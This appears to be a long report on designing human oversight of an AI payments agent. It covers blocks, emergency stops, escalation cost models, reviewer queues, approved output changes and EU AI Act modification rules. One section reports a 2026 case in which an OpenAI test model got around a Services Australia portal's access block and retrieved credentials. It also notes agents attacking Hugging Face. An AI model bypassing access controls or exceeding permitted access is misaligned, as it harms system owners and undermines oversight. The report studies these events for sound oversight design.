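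The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the new block or to the hospitals' existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure, 57.2% of alerts succeeded in the group with the new block and 13.5% in the other group. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the first group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none came to harm. The board had initially rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

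The 57.2% figure is less impressive than it looks. Some patients need both drugs, and a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed also counted as a success. The trial measured what doctors ordered, not how much bleeding the block prevented. If the block prevented even one serious bleed, four harmless delays might have been worth it.

The trial also tested a fixed rule about two drugs, without AI, and the block stopped a person's decision, whereas our operator blocks a machine's. The trial is still relevant to how people react to a firm block. Some will give up even when they were right. For example, a clerk who has to fill in a long form to release a valid payment may put it off until the next day.

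Later studies mostly favour firm blocks, though few are randomised. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed blocks that a clinician could not lift without someone else's approval. These blocks did better than softer alerts in three of the four studies that compared the two, but there were also reports of delayed care and staff working around the blocks.

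Weak study designs may make alerts in general look more effective than they are. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies. About nine in ten of the non-randomised studies found that alerts improved prescribing, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials. Most of the 69 did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and only a handful measured patient outcomes.

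Hospitals have also used hard blocks on unnecessary tests for *C. difficile*, a gut infection. Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, describe a North Carolina hospital that replaced an ordinary alert, which had no effect, with a hard block and had a specialist physician approve exceptions. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports that a hard block reduced unnecessary testing elsewhere, with no reported harm from delayed tests. Most hospital patients with diarrhoea don't have this infection, so a hard block on testing is less likely than a block on a drug to keep someone from urgent treatment.

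Softer prompts can also work if they tell the doctor something specific. CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* describes two randomised trials of prompts based on each patient's risk of a drug-resistant infection. The results suggest that such prompts can safely reduce the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics in patients at low risk. A doctor shown one relevant number about the patient has more reason to stop and think than a trader shown hundreds of lines of warnings.

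Our company should therefore reserve hard blocks for payments that are almost certainly wrong, such as one for ten times the largest invoice it has ever received. Such a payment will occasionally be right, so the company will need a procedure for lifting the block. For doubtful payments, it should use soft blocks with a message that describes the problem, such as "This supplier has used the same account for six years, and this invoice gives a different one."

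### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Stopping the AI system in the middle of its work is harder than refusing a single payment. To pay an invoice, the system marks the invoice as approved, creates a payment order, sends the order to the bank and then marks the invoice as paid. If the operator stops the system just after it sends the order, the bank makes the payment, but the company's records still show the invoice as unpaid. A clerk paying urgent bills by hand may then pay it again.

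The company can avoid most of this by letting the system finish its current payment before it halts, which takes a few seconds and leaves the records in order. But this doesn't help if the current payment is the one going to the fraudster, so the operator also needs an emergency stop that cuts the system's access to the bank at once. After an emergency stop, staff should compare the company's records with the bank's list of payments before they pay anything by hand. Giving each invoice a unique reference number also helps, because the accounting software can then reject a second payment with the same number.

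Cancelling does not always undo what has already happened. When the Citigroup trader cancelled the basket, 283 of the 284 orders the algorithm had received were already partly complete. The firm stopped selling, but it had already made $1.4 billion of unintended sales.

It could have been far worse, but the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so in about 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had been given. Our company could copy this by sending its evening batch in ten groups of 30 payments, a few minutes apart. If the operator notices something wrong after the second group, she can still stop the other 240 payments.

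The company should also test its stops before it needs them. After looking at the risk position, the Citigroup trader took about three and a half minutes to find and cancel the basket, while the basket was pushing the market down. The tests should include high volumes, because a stop button that works with three payments in the queue may not work with 600. The European Commission regulation requires investment firms to test every year that their systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest volumes of the past six months.

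### What ends a pause

Anyone who pauses something should write down a condition for ending the pause that another person can check, such as "until the supplier confirms the account by phone" rather than "until we are happy with it". The condition also has to match the reason for stopping. If the operator stopped the system because forty invoices named the same new account, an hour without more of them proves little, since the fraudster may be waiting. It would be better to wait until someone has found out how the account number got into the invoices.

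If nobody acts within the time limit, our company keeps the payment on hold. Citigroup's price control similarly kept an order suspended until someone on the monitoring desk resumed it. If all the suspended orders had restarted automatically after ten minutes, some of that $163 billion would have been back on sale before the trader cancelled anything.

One American hospital chose the opposite default. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe a hard block on certain *C. difficile* tests, which doctors could override only with approval from an infection specialist. The hospital applied the block only between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, presumably so that doctors on the night shift could still order a necessary test when nobody was available to approve it. Some unnecessary tests will go through outside those hours, which a hospital can tolerate. A payments company can't do the same, because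 fraudsters would soon learn to send their invoices in the evening.

British banks have a legal time limit of this kind. A bank normally has to deliver a payment within the UK by the end of the next business day. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, it may take until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It has to establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and it may use the extra time only to find out whether it should make the payment, for example by contacting the customer or the police.

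The bank must also tell the customer that the payment is delayed, why, and what information it needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful. If the delay costs the customer interest or charges, the bank has to cover them, which gives it a reason to work quickly even when it has days left. Once the time is up, it has to either make the payment or refuse it.

The British rule requires more evidence than our company does, but allows a longer delay. Our operator may hold a payment because something looks odd, but only for a few hours. If she wants to hold it for days, she should have grounds she can put in writing, and someone else should agree that they are good enough.

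## Escalating a case, and when to block at once

A hold gives someone time to decide what to do with a payment. At our company the operator can settle many cases herself by phoning the supplier. If she can't reach the supplier, or sees something odd that no other row of the authority table covers, she escalates the case to the finance director. Escalating takes up his time and delays the payment, so she would do better to block some payments at once.

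### What goes to the finance director

Suppose the operator holds the 10,000 payment at ten on Monday morning. She phones the supplier twice, on the number the company already had, and nobody answers. At two o'clock her four-hour limit expires and the case goes to the finance director.

The procedure should name the finance director and a deputy, not "the finance department", because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague has picked up the case. Whoever receives it needs authority that the operator lacks, or it will have to be escalated again. That person also mustn't be involved in the case. If the email asking for the new account seems to come from the finance director, the operator should send the case to the chief executive.

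Tallam defines an escalation by three inputs: the current state of the agent's work, the context of the escalation and the authority that will decide. For our payment, the state is an order on hold that will miss the evening batch unless someone releases it. The context is the invoice, the old and new account numbers, the "no match" result, the two unanswered calls and a sentence on what the operator suspects. The authority is the director, who should get all of this in one message, along with the deadline for his answer.

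Some of the evidence should come from outside the AI system. Shankar proposes that the trigger for human attention, the information the person sees and the power to interrupt should each be independent of the system being overseen. He makes this proposal in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He is a governance adviser promoting his own framework, but the test is easy to apply. Our payee check comes from the bank, and the hold is a function of the payment software, so both pass. The AI system's summary of an invoice would fail because it would repeat any mistake the system had made in reading the invoice, so the director needs to see the invoice itself.

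The company should also limit the finance director to four answers: release the payment, block it, hold it until a stated time for a stated reason, or stop the whole system. He can't answer with a different account number, because changing one also requires the purchasing clerk. In Tallam's design, whoever receives an escalation can respond with any of the measures available to the control software. That suits a software engineer, but a busy finance director might reply "looks odd, be careful", which doesn't tell the operator what to do with the payment.

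The director has two hours to answer, after which the case goes to his deputy, who has another two. Software can track these deadlines and send the messages. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a policy check should return a decision together with a list of duties, such as obtaining human approval or notifying someone. The operator then wouldn't have to remember to chase the director. The paper comes from a company, SuperAgentX AI, and describes a design without reporting results from its use.

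The software also needs an instruction for when nobody replies. Under Tallam's definitions, a paused agent carries on when the time limit runs out, the software re-evaluates a deferred action at its deadline and often pauses or escalates it, and an escalated action waits until the person responds. Pausing is therefore unsuitable for suspicious payments, which our company never releases just because a time limit has run out.

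Waiting indefinitely is safer, but the supplier goes unpaid and nobody tells them why. Our company therefore holds the payment only until the end of the next working day. If neither the director nor the deputy has answered by then, the software refuses the payment and the operator tells the supplier, who can ask for it again.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to escalate depends mostly on the probability *p* that the payment is bad. The company can estimate *p* for each trigger from past cases and specify in its authority table which triggers to escalate, so that the operator doesn't have to do the calculation during a call with a supplier.

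The example's costs get letters here: *H* is the 10,000 lost on a bad payment, *B* the 200 for blocking a good one and *c* the 5 an hour for delaying a good one. The review adds four more invented figures:

- *t*, the time a review takes, is 4 hours.
- *r*, the cost of the reviewer's work, is 20 per case.
- *m*, the share of bad payments that the reviewer lets through, is 10%.
- *f*, the share of good payments that the reviewer wrongly refuses, is 5%.

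Releasing a payment costs *pH* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, since blocking a bad payment costs nothing.

Escalating has a longer formula:

*r* + (1 − *p*)(*ct* + *fB*) + *pmH*

The company always pays for the director's time, *r*. If the payment is good, the company also bears four hours of delay, and one time in twenty the director wrongly refuses it. If the payment is bad, one time in ten he misses it and the company loses 10,000. With the figures above, the expected cost is 20 + (1 − *p*)(20 + 10) + 1,000*p*, or 50 + 970*p*.

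Escalating costs the same as releasing when 10,000*p* = 50 + 970*p*, so *p* is about 0.55%. It costs the same as blocking when 200 − 200*p* = 50 + 970*p*, so *p* is about 12.8%. The operator should therefore release a payment if *p* is below 0.55%, block it at once if *p* is above 12.8%, and escalate anything in between.

| Probability that the payment is bad | Release | Block | Escalate, 4-hour review | Escalate, 24-hour review |
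|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **10** | 200 | 51 | 151 |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | **60** | 159 |
| 3% | 300 | 194 | **79** | 176 |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | **99** | 194 |
| 20% | 2,000 | **160** | 244 | 324 |

The figures in bold mark the cheapest choices when a review takes four hours. If it takes 24 hours, escalation is cheapest only when the chance that the payment is bad is between about 1.6% and 4.7%, which in the table covers only the 3% row. The operator should then release the payment with a 1% chance of being bad and block the one with a 5% chance.

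Beyond about 30 hours, escalation never has the lowest expected loss. A review is most useful at a probability of about 2%, where releasing and blocking both have an expected loss of about 196 and the operator has no good reason to prefer either. If the expected loss from a review exceeds 196 even at that point, either releasing or blocking is better than escalating at every probability.

The company shouldn't treat the upper limit of 12.8% as exact, because the model assumes that the director misses one bad payment in ten, however suspicious the payments look. For a payment with an even chance of being fraudulent, blocking costs 100 in the model and escalating costs 535, nearly all of which comes from the bad payments he lets through. But a director who knew that the odds were even would probably refuse to pay without firm confirmation, and escalation would then remain worthwhile at probabilities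 above 12.8%.

A careless reviewer is worse than a slow one. If a review takes four hours and the reviewer misses at least about three in four bad payments, escalation isn't worthwhile at any probability. A miss rate that high is plausible, since testers in Anthropic's test of its coding agent approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A finance director looking at one odd invoice will probably do better than someone approving commands all afternoon, but the company should check this before relying on him.

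The cost of delay also varies more than it does in the model. Holding an invoice until tomorrow costs almost nothing if it isn't due for three weeks. With *c* at zero, escalation is cheapest between about 0.33% and 14.3%, even if the director takes a week. So if the director is slow, the operator should check the due date before she blocks the payment.

### How a queue forms

The four hours have to cover both the time a case waits and the time someone works on it. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per case can still take a day to answer if enough other cases are ahead in the queue.

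Suppose cases arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, and one reviewer can clear an average of μ an hour. If the time each case needs also varies at random, in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from arrival to answer is

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who can clear six cases an hour and receives five has an average completion time of 1/(6 − 5), or one hour. If the reviewer receives 5.75 cases an hour, the average is four hours, the figure we used for a review. At 5.97 it is 33 hours, so on average no case would be worth escalating. The last two rates differ by about one case every four and a half hours.

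This happens because a reviewer can't save up spare time. If no cases arrive between nine and ten, he loses that hour. When ten arrive together at eleven, he has to work through them in the gaps between later cases, and at 5.97 cases an hour there are hardly any.

These are long-run averages, and a queue can take months to grow to 33 hours. A sudden rush is the more likely problem. At 60 payments an hour, with 4% going to new accounts, the reviewer gets 2.4 cases an hour and answers in about 17 minutes on average. Then the payee check fails, the software treats every missing answer as "no match", and ten cases an hour arrive for five hours. The reviewer clears 30 of the 50, leaving 20 that will take more than three hours to review.

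Adding a second reviewer would cut the average completion time from 33 hours to about 13 minutes, if the two share a single queue of 5.97 cases an hour and each can clear six. Asking the first reviewer to hurry would cost less, but he would probably miss more bad payments, and his review is no use if he misses most of them. If the company can't find a second person for the whole day, the deputy could at least join in whenever more than a few cases are waiting.

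### Choosing which cases to escalate

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed when a pattern-recognition system, such as one that reads printed characters, should refuse to classify an input. Under Chow's rule, the system refuses when the probability that its best answer is correct falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a refusal is compared with an error. The operator's choice looks like a more complex version of this one, with "release" and "block" as the possible answers and escalation as the refusal.

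But Chow's rule gives a refusal a fixed cost, whatever happens to the input afterwards. If escalating a payment always cost 50, the operator would have to escalate every payment between 0.5% and 75%. The actual upper limit is 12.8% because the person who receives the case also makes mistakes. A company that treats human review as a fixed cost will send its reviewers many payments that it should block at once.

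A later line of research, called learning to defer, takes the person's mistakes into account. The method learns from records of human decisions which cases a person is likely to get right, rather than handing over every case the model is unsure about. For example, the finance director may be good at spotting an invented supplier but no better than the software at noticing two swapped digits. The company should then send him invoices with suspicious suppliers and leave swapped digits to the software. The method needs many past cases with known outcomes, and a company that receives a few dozen false invoices a year won't have enough.

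More recent work on deferral also limits how many cases each person can take. Our company could do the same without training anything. When there are too many cases for the reviewer, the company should give him the ones where his judgement saves the most money, which are payments with around a 2% chance of being bad. Reviewing one of those would save about 127, compared with 33 for a payment with a 10% chance.

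When the queue is long, the company can assign a higher cost to the reviewer's time in its calculation. If each review costs 100 instead of 20, escalation is the cheapest choice only between about 1.4% and 6%. The operator then releases the payments just below that range and blocks those just above it. The director should approve the busy-day limits beforehand, because an operator facing a long queue will be tempted to release payments just to shorten it.

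### Pausing everything while someone looks

The same reasoning applies to stopping the whole system. Suppose the system sends 60 payments an hour, each as soon as it is ready. The operator finds signs that it has started misreading account numbers, and checking whether it has will take four hours.

If she stops the system, 240 payments pile up. The earliest waits four hours and the last hardly at all, so the average wait is two hours. At 5 per payment per hour, the delay costs 240 × 2 × 5, or 2,400.

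If she lets the system run, it sends all 240 payments. If one in 1,000 is bad, the expected loss is 0.24 × 10,000, which is also 2,400. So she should stop the system if she thinks it is getting more than about one payment in 1,000 wrong.

The threshold is *ct*/2*H*, so it rises in proportion to the length of the review, *t*. It doesn't depend on the number of payments an hour, because more payments increase the delay and the losses in the same proportion. The company's authority table gives the finance director one hour to review a stop, so stopping costs only 150 and is worthwhile once about one payment in 4,000 is bad. If he took 24 hours, about six payments in 1,000 would have to be bad.

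Only the bad payments that a full stop prevents should count in its favor. If three invoices name the same new account, the operator can hold just those three, so a full stop is worth its cost only if it prevents enough other bad payments that she hasn't found. Holding only the payments to new accounts would cost about 96 over the four hours.

### What the model leaves out

The company will rarely know *p*. If ten of the last 200 payments with a "no match" result turned out to be bad, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 9%. With a four-hour review, escalating is cheapest across that whole range, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. With a 24-hour review, the operator should escalate at 3% and block at 9%, but choosing wrongly between the two costs less than 50 per payment, while releasing the payment would cost much more.

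A new trigger is harder to judge. If it has fired 50 times and every payment turned out to be good, the true rate of bad payments could still be as high as about 6%. Escalating costs at most 50 more than releasing if the payments are all good, while releasing costs nearly 500 more than escalating if 6% of them are bad. So the company should escalate until it has more cases. Reviews also show how many of the payments were bad, a benefit not included in the model.

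*p* shouldn't come from the AI system's own confidence score. If it did, and the system was 99.9% sure that an invoice was genuine, *p* would be 0.1% and the operator would release the payment. Shankar objects to triggers based on confidence scores, several of which appear among the examples in the Financial Stability Board's report, because a system that is confident in a wrong answer won't escalate the case. Many companies may also rely on the same underlying model, so a fault in its confidence scores could stop all of them from noticing its mistakes at the same time. A confidence score is still useful as a reason to escalate more cases, but a high score shouldn't cancel a trigger from another source, such as the bank's payee check.

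Fraudsters can also adapt to the limits by splitting invoices. An invoice for 10,000 with a 5% chance of being bad goes to the director, but ten invoices for 1,000 from the same fraudster might each go straight through, because releasing an invoice of that size costs 50 on average and escalating it costs about 54. The software should therefore add up everything owed to a new account before it decides.

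In the model, the company also never recovers a bad payment. If the bank could usually recover half, *H* would be 5,000 and escalation would be cheapest between about 1.1% and 22.4%. Because the model uses average losses, it understates the harm from payments so large that losing one would close the company. On average, a 1% chance of losing a million costs the same as losing 10,000 for certain, but a company with 800,000 in the bank could survive only the smaller loss. For payments of that size, the company should require a review however low the probability seems.

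The costs also fall on different people. The 200 for blocking a good payment covers the company's late fee and extra work, but not the supplier's losses. A freelance translator waiting for a month's income might miss her rent if her payment is blocked. If the company counted her losses and set *B* at 1,000, it would block payments only above about a 47% chance of being bad, rather than 12.8%, and escalate those in between. Its accounts give it no reason to do this, because the missed rent is not its expense.

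### A late warning to Australia

The problem of who bears the consequences is worse when an organisation has to warn outsiders, because the organisation may face embarrassment while the people it fails to warn face the danger. A case from 2026 shows how long such a warning can take to arrive.

In June, OpenAI was testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal blocked access to some of the information, and the model found a way around the block, as Australian ministers explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

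Emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament show what happened next. The dates below are in Australian time, as given in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 days |
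| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | Almost 36 hours |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline | About 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 4 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to the email, using 18 June as the starting date. For most of that time OpenAI didn't know about the breach, so faster escalation couldn't have helped. It found the activity in a review of old training and evaluation runs, which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The 29 days OpenAI took to send the email after recording the incident are harder to defend.

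OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But the portal had a hole that let a stranger run commands on a government server, and someone else could have found it. OpenAI could have sent a warning marked "unconfirmed" while it kept investigating, and Services Australia might have spent a few hours checking it.

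HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying reporting by *The Guardian*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. Critics faulted OpenAI for not raising the breach at the meeting. Whether Altman knew about the breach by then would matter less under a good procedure, which gives a named person the job of telling the government.

OpenAI had a reporting framework, but it dealt with publication. Tom's Hardware describes a "Slow Track" for incidents that affect a third party, which OpenAI justifies on security grounds. It makes sense to withhold details of a vulnerability until the owner has fixed it, but that is a reason to tell the owner sooner, since the owner can't fix it without knowing about it.

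The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. The analysts who later investigated the warning worked in a 24-hour operations centre, so a phone call might have saved a day and a half.

Once staff had read the email, they spent four more days confirming the flaw and deciding what to do. Perhaps they should have taken the site offline at once and checked afterwards, since losing a statistics site for an afternoon does little harm. But if agencies took websites down whenever they received an unverified email, hoaxers would soon take advantage. The agency could have phoned OpenAI on Friday the 11th to ask whether the email was genuine. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, contacted the company only on the 16th, after the portal had gone offline.

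The contents of the warning also caused trouble. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. On 18 September a briefing for the minister repeated this and called the incident "low impact". Ten days later, OpenAI apologised for the incidents and its handling of them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's summary, OpenAI now listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from the portal.

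Incident reports often change as investigators learn more. OpenAI still found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed, and ministers described the impact as relatively minor. But even after a month of validation, the first warning contained a mistake, or at least an omission, that mattered for how urgently the agency should act. The agency was right to check its own logs instead of relying on the company's account of what the model had done.

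The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Kwon also said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. He said this let the company tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but it is only one case, and the account comes from the company itself.

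On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of the incident. Infobae reports that AI companies will have to disclose immediately when a model acts out of control, but the government's statement gives no deadlines or penalties and doesn't define such behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting, but doesn't create a duty to report. The government says it wants to introduce AI safety legislation before the end of the year, so a legal deadline for reporting may follow.

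Our payments company could face a smaller version of OpenAI's situation. The operator might discover that a fraudster has broken into a supplier's mailbox. Her company has already stopped its own payment and has little to gain from warning anyone, but the supplier's other customers may be about to pay false invoices. The authority table should therefore require her to contact the supplier the same day, even if she isn't sure. She should phone, because the fraudster may be reading the supplier's email.

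## Modifying an output by an approved procedure

The finance director can release the 10,000 payment, block it, hold it or stop the whole system. Suppose he and the operator both suspect that the invoice is real and only the new account number is false. Paying the supplier at the old account would be sensible, but none of the four options lets him do that.

The company has a reason for not letting the operator change a payment. If she blocks it, everyone knows that the invoice is unpaid, the money is still in the bank, and the supplier may complain. If she changes it, she creates a new payment that the AI system never proposed and nobody has tested. The new payment also looks like all the others, so a clerk who checks the month's payments may trust it because the AI system is usually right, even though the operator chose the account.

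Still, some changes are much safer than others, and a company can approve the safer ones in advance.

### Six kinds of change

The easiest change to approve is masking, or hiding part of the data. Suppose the AI system drafts an email that contains a supplier's full account number. The software can replace all but the last four digits before the email goes out. The company can test this rule on a thousand old emails, and a mistake in it won't transfer money. In Tallam's example, an agent is about to pass a sensitive identifier to a tool, and the control software replaces it with a token, a stand-in code that refers to the real value without revealing it.

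Masking can still make an output misleading. An opinion article published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, gives the hypothetical example of an AI assistant that is asked to summarise a sensitive transaction and retrieves some documents the employee has no right to see. One option in the article is to continue in a reduced form, for example by hiding fields or using fewer documents. According to the article, most companies can't yet intervene like this while a system is running. If the missing documents describe a dispute with the supplier, the employee gets a summary that makes the deal look sounder than it is. The summary should therefore at least mention that something is missing.

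The company can also narrow the AI system's permissions. After a fraud warning, the operator might limit its payments for the afternoon to accounts the company has paid before. In Tallam's version, the remaining permissions must be a strict subset of the original ones, so the agent gains no new power. Narrower permissions can still cause problems. If the system may approve invoices but not send payments, approved invoices will pile up unpaid. An agent blocked from doing a task one way may also try another, as OpenAI's model did at the Australian statistics portal.

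Correcting a field from a verified record needs more care. If the AI system swaps two digits of an account number, the operator can press a button that copies the number from the supplier's record. She doesn't type anything, so she can't add a mistake. But if the record is wrong, the correction will be wrong too. For example, if a fraudster had the supplier's record changed, the payment would go to the fraudster.

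A prepared response replaces the whole output with text the company wrote earlier. For instance, the AI system's draft reply to a supplier might mention that the payee check failed, which would help a fraudster reading the supplier's email. The operator could instead send a standard message saying that the company has received the invoice and will phone if it has questions. A lawyer needs to check that message only once. The company also has to define when the message is appropriate, because it shouldn't go to a supplier who writes that a payment is three weeks late.

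When the operator can rewrite an output freely, the company can approve who does the editing but can't approve the text in advance. Our company lets her edit draft emails because a clumsy sentence rarely does much harm. But she could commit the company to a payment date by writing "we'll pay on Friday", or invite fraud by writing "please reply with your new bank details". The company can forbid both, and have the software hold any email that contains a payment date or asks for an account number.

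The most extensive modification is to replace the AI system's decision. For example, the system rejects a translator's invoice and the finance director pays it, or the system proposes paying 10,000 and he pays 6,000 because part of the delivery arrived broken. In such cases, the company can settle in advance only who decides, what evidence they use and who checks the decision. It should record the result as the director's decision, or it will credit the system with his judgement when it next reviews the system's performance.

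The company can test masking, narrowing, corrections from a record and prepared responses on old cases, because anyone who follows the rule gets the same result. When people rewrite outputs freely or replace decisions, the result depends on who makes the change, so the company can test only those people.

### What an approved change looks like

The company could adopt a procedure, "pay the account on record", to supply the answer that was missing on Monday afternoon. An approved change should meet five conditions.

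| Condition | In this procedure |
|---|---|
| Defined input | The payee check returns "no match" for the account on the invoice, the warehouse has received the goods, and the company has paid the account on record at least three times |
| Bounded change | The software copies the account number from the supplier's record; the operator can't type a number or change the amount |
| Check on the result | The payee check runs again and must return "match", or the payment stays on hold |
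| Original kept | The log stores the AI system's first instruction next to the changed one |
| Named author | The log shows the operator's name, and the notice to the supplier explains that a person changed the account |

The operator still can't choose where the money goes, so this doesn't undermine the rule that she can't change account numbers. The company would need to add a row to the authority table and a button to her screen.

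If a fraudster has broken into the supplier's mailbox and altered a real invoice, this procedure gets the money to the real supplier on time, which is better than a block. If the supplier did change banks and has closed the old account, the payment comes back and the company starts again, at about the usual cost of 200. So the change should rarely cost more than a block, provided that the company owes the money. The procedure requires that the goods have arrived because, if the fraudster had invented the whole invoice, the company would be sending a supplier 10,000 it didn't owe and would have to ask for it back.

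The company can test the procedure before using it by applying the rule to each of last year's "no match" cases and counting how many payments would have reached the right supplier.

It also has to tell the AI system about the correction. Otherwise the system might email the supplier that the money has gone to the new account, and propose the same wrong number next month.

Tallam says the control software can, among other things, modify the record of an action before sealing it. For payments, the company should let people add to a record but never overwrite the original.

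### Testing the reasons for the limits

The most obvious argument for limiting changes is that the company validated the AI system on thousands of old invoices, and those tests provide no evidence about a payment that the operator has altered. But they provide little evidence about a doubtful original either, because a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 overall may be wrong one time in 20 when the payee check returns "no match". The lack of testing is therefore a reason to block a doubtful payment rather than change it, but not a reason to send the original. It no longer applies once the company has tested the change itself, as it can with a switch to the account on record.

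Equal treatment matters most where people compete. If a recruiter raises one applicant's score because her covering letter was charming, everyone she overtakes moves down without knowing why. Our suppliers don't compete like this, but the operator might correct invoices from suppliers she likes and block the same mistake from a stranger. Unfair changes are harder to find than unfair blocks because blocked suppliers complain and favoured ones don't. This is an argument only against free editing. A rule that corrects the same mistake in the same way for everyone probably treats suppliers more equally than a ban on changes, which leaves them waiting while those who complain most are dealt with first.

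If a payment goes wrong after an operator changed it, the company has to find out whether the AI system or the operator caused the loss. That is a good reason to keep the system's original version and the operator's name on file, but a weak reason to forbid the change. With both on file, responsibility may even be clearer than for an unchanged payment, where the operator can say that she relied on the system when she clicked "release".

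In our example, the best reason to control modifications more strictly than blocks is misuse by insiders. An operator who can only block a payment can annoy a supplier, or perhaps demand a favour for lifting the block, but one who can change the account number can steal the money. The risk depends on what the change can do. Hiding part of an account number in an email doesn't let anyone steal money, so the company doesn't need two people to approve it.

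Later steps in the pipeline may also treat a changed output as an ordinary one. When the payee check is down, our company pays only accounts that it has safely paid before. If the operator once sent money to the wrong account and nobody noticed, that account now counts as safe.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a similar problem in an imaginary hospital. One vendor's AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its risk scores on newer patients, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system, though unchanged, may now perform worse because its makers tested it with the old scores. Blocking an output can also disrupt later steps, but staff are more likely to notice a missing score than one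 whose meaning has changed.

### Changing the system instead of one output

The hospital's vendor changed the system itself, which has much wider effects than changing a single output. Our operator affects one payment when she corrects an invoice, but if she adds a line to the AI system's instructions telling it to ignore differences of less than 5% between an invoice and its order, she affects every payment until someone removes the line. A dishonest supplier could then add 4% to every bill.

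The AI Act has rules for "substantial modifications" of high-risk systems. They don't cover supplier payments, but they can cover AI that a company uses to rank job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider didn't foresee or plan in that first assessment. Schnurr explains that the change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. EU product law has long used a similar test, based on whether a change creates a new hazard or increases risk.

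Correcting one applicant's score probably doesn't meet the definition, because it doesn't change the system. Changing a setting might meet it, as in one of Schnurr's examples, where a human resources department uses the vendor's interface to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

Schnurr also suggests examples of possible substantial modifications for the Commission's guidelines, which were still in preparation in June 2026. These examples include new instructions that unlock new capabilities, changes to filters and changes to human oversight. On that view, even giving an operator new editing powers could count if it affected compliance.

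A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the company already using it continues to do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. This is because the law should treat the changed system as a new one, according to the Commission's *Recital 128* page. The Digital Omnibus has amended Article 43, so companies should check the current wording.

Under the Act's supply-chain rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, whoever makes the modification also becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider no longer holds that role, but normally has to help the new one by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes.

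This may be less demanding in practice than it sounds, because the provider of a recruitment system does the assessment without an outside body. Schnurr adds that, under the EU's general product guidance, companies needn't repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. The consequences are greater for an older system, because a significant change to its design ends its exemption from the Act. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the recitals call for this assessment to be made for each type and model.

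The Act also allows changes that the provider planned, much as an approved procedure allows changes to a single output. Suppose the vendor of the ranking system tested shortlist cut-offs between 60 and 80 and included that range in its assessment. A customer who moves the cut-off from 75 to 70 stays within the plan, but setting it at 40 may fall outside it.

Article 43(4) makes this allowance explicit for systems that continue to learn after launch. A change isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The article mentions only learning systems, which leaves some doubt about ordinary updates. But the definition in Article 3 has no such limit, and Schnurr thinks the recalibration that the hospital vendor declared beforehand would probably not count as substantial.

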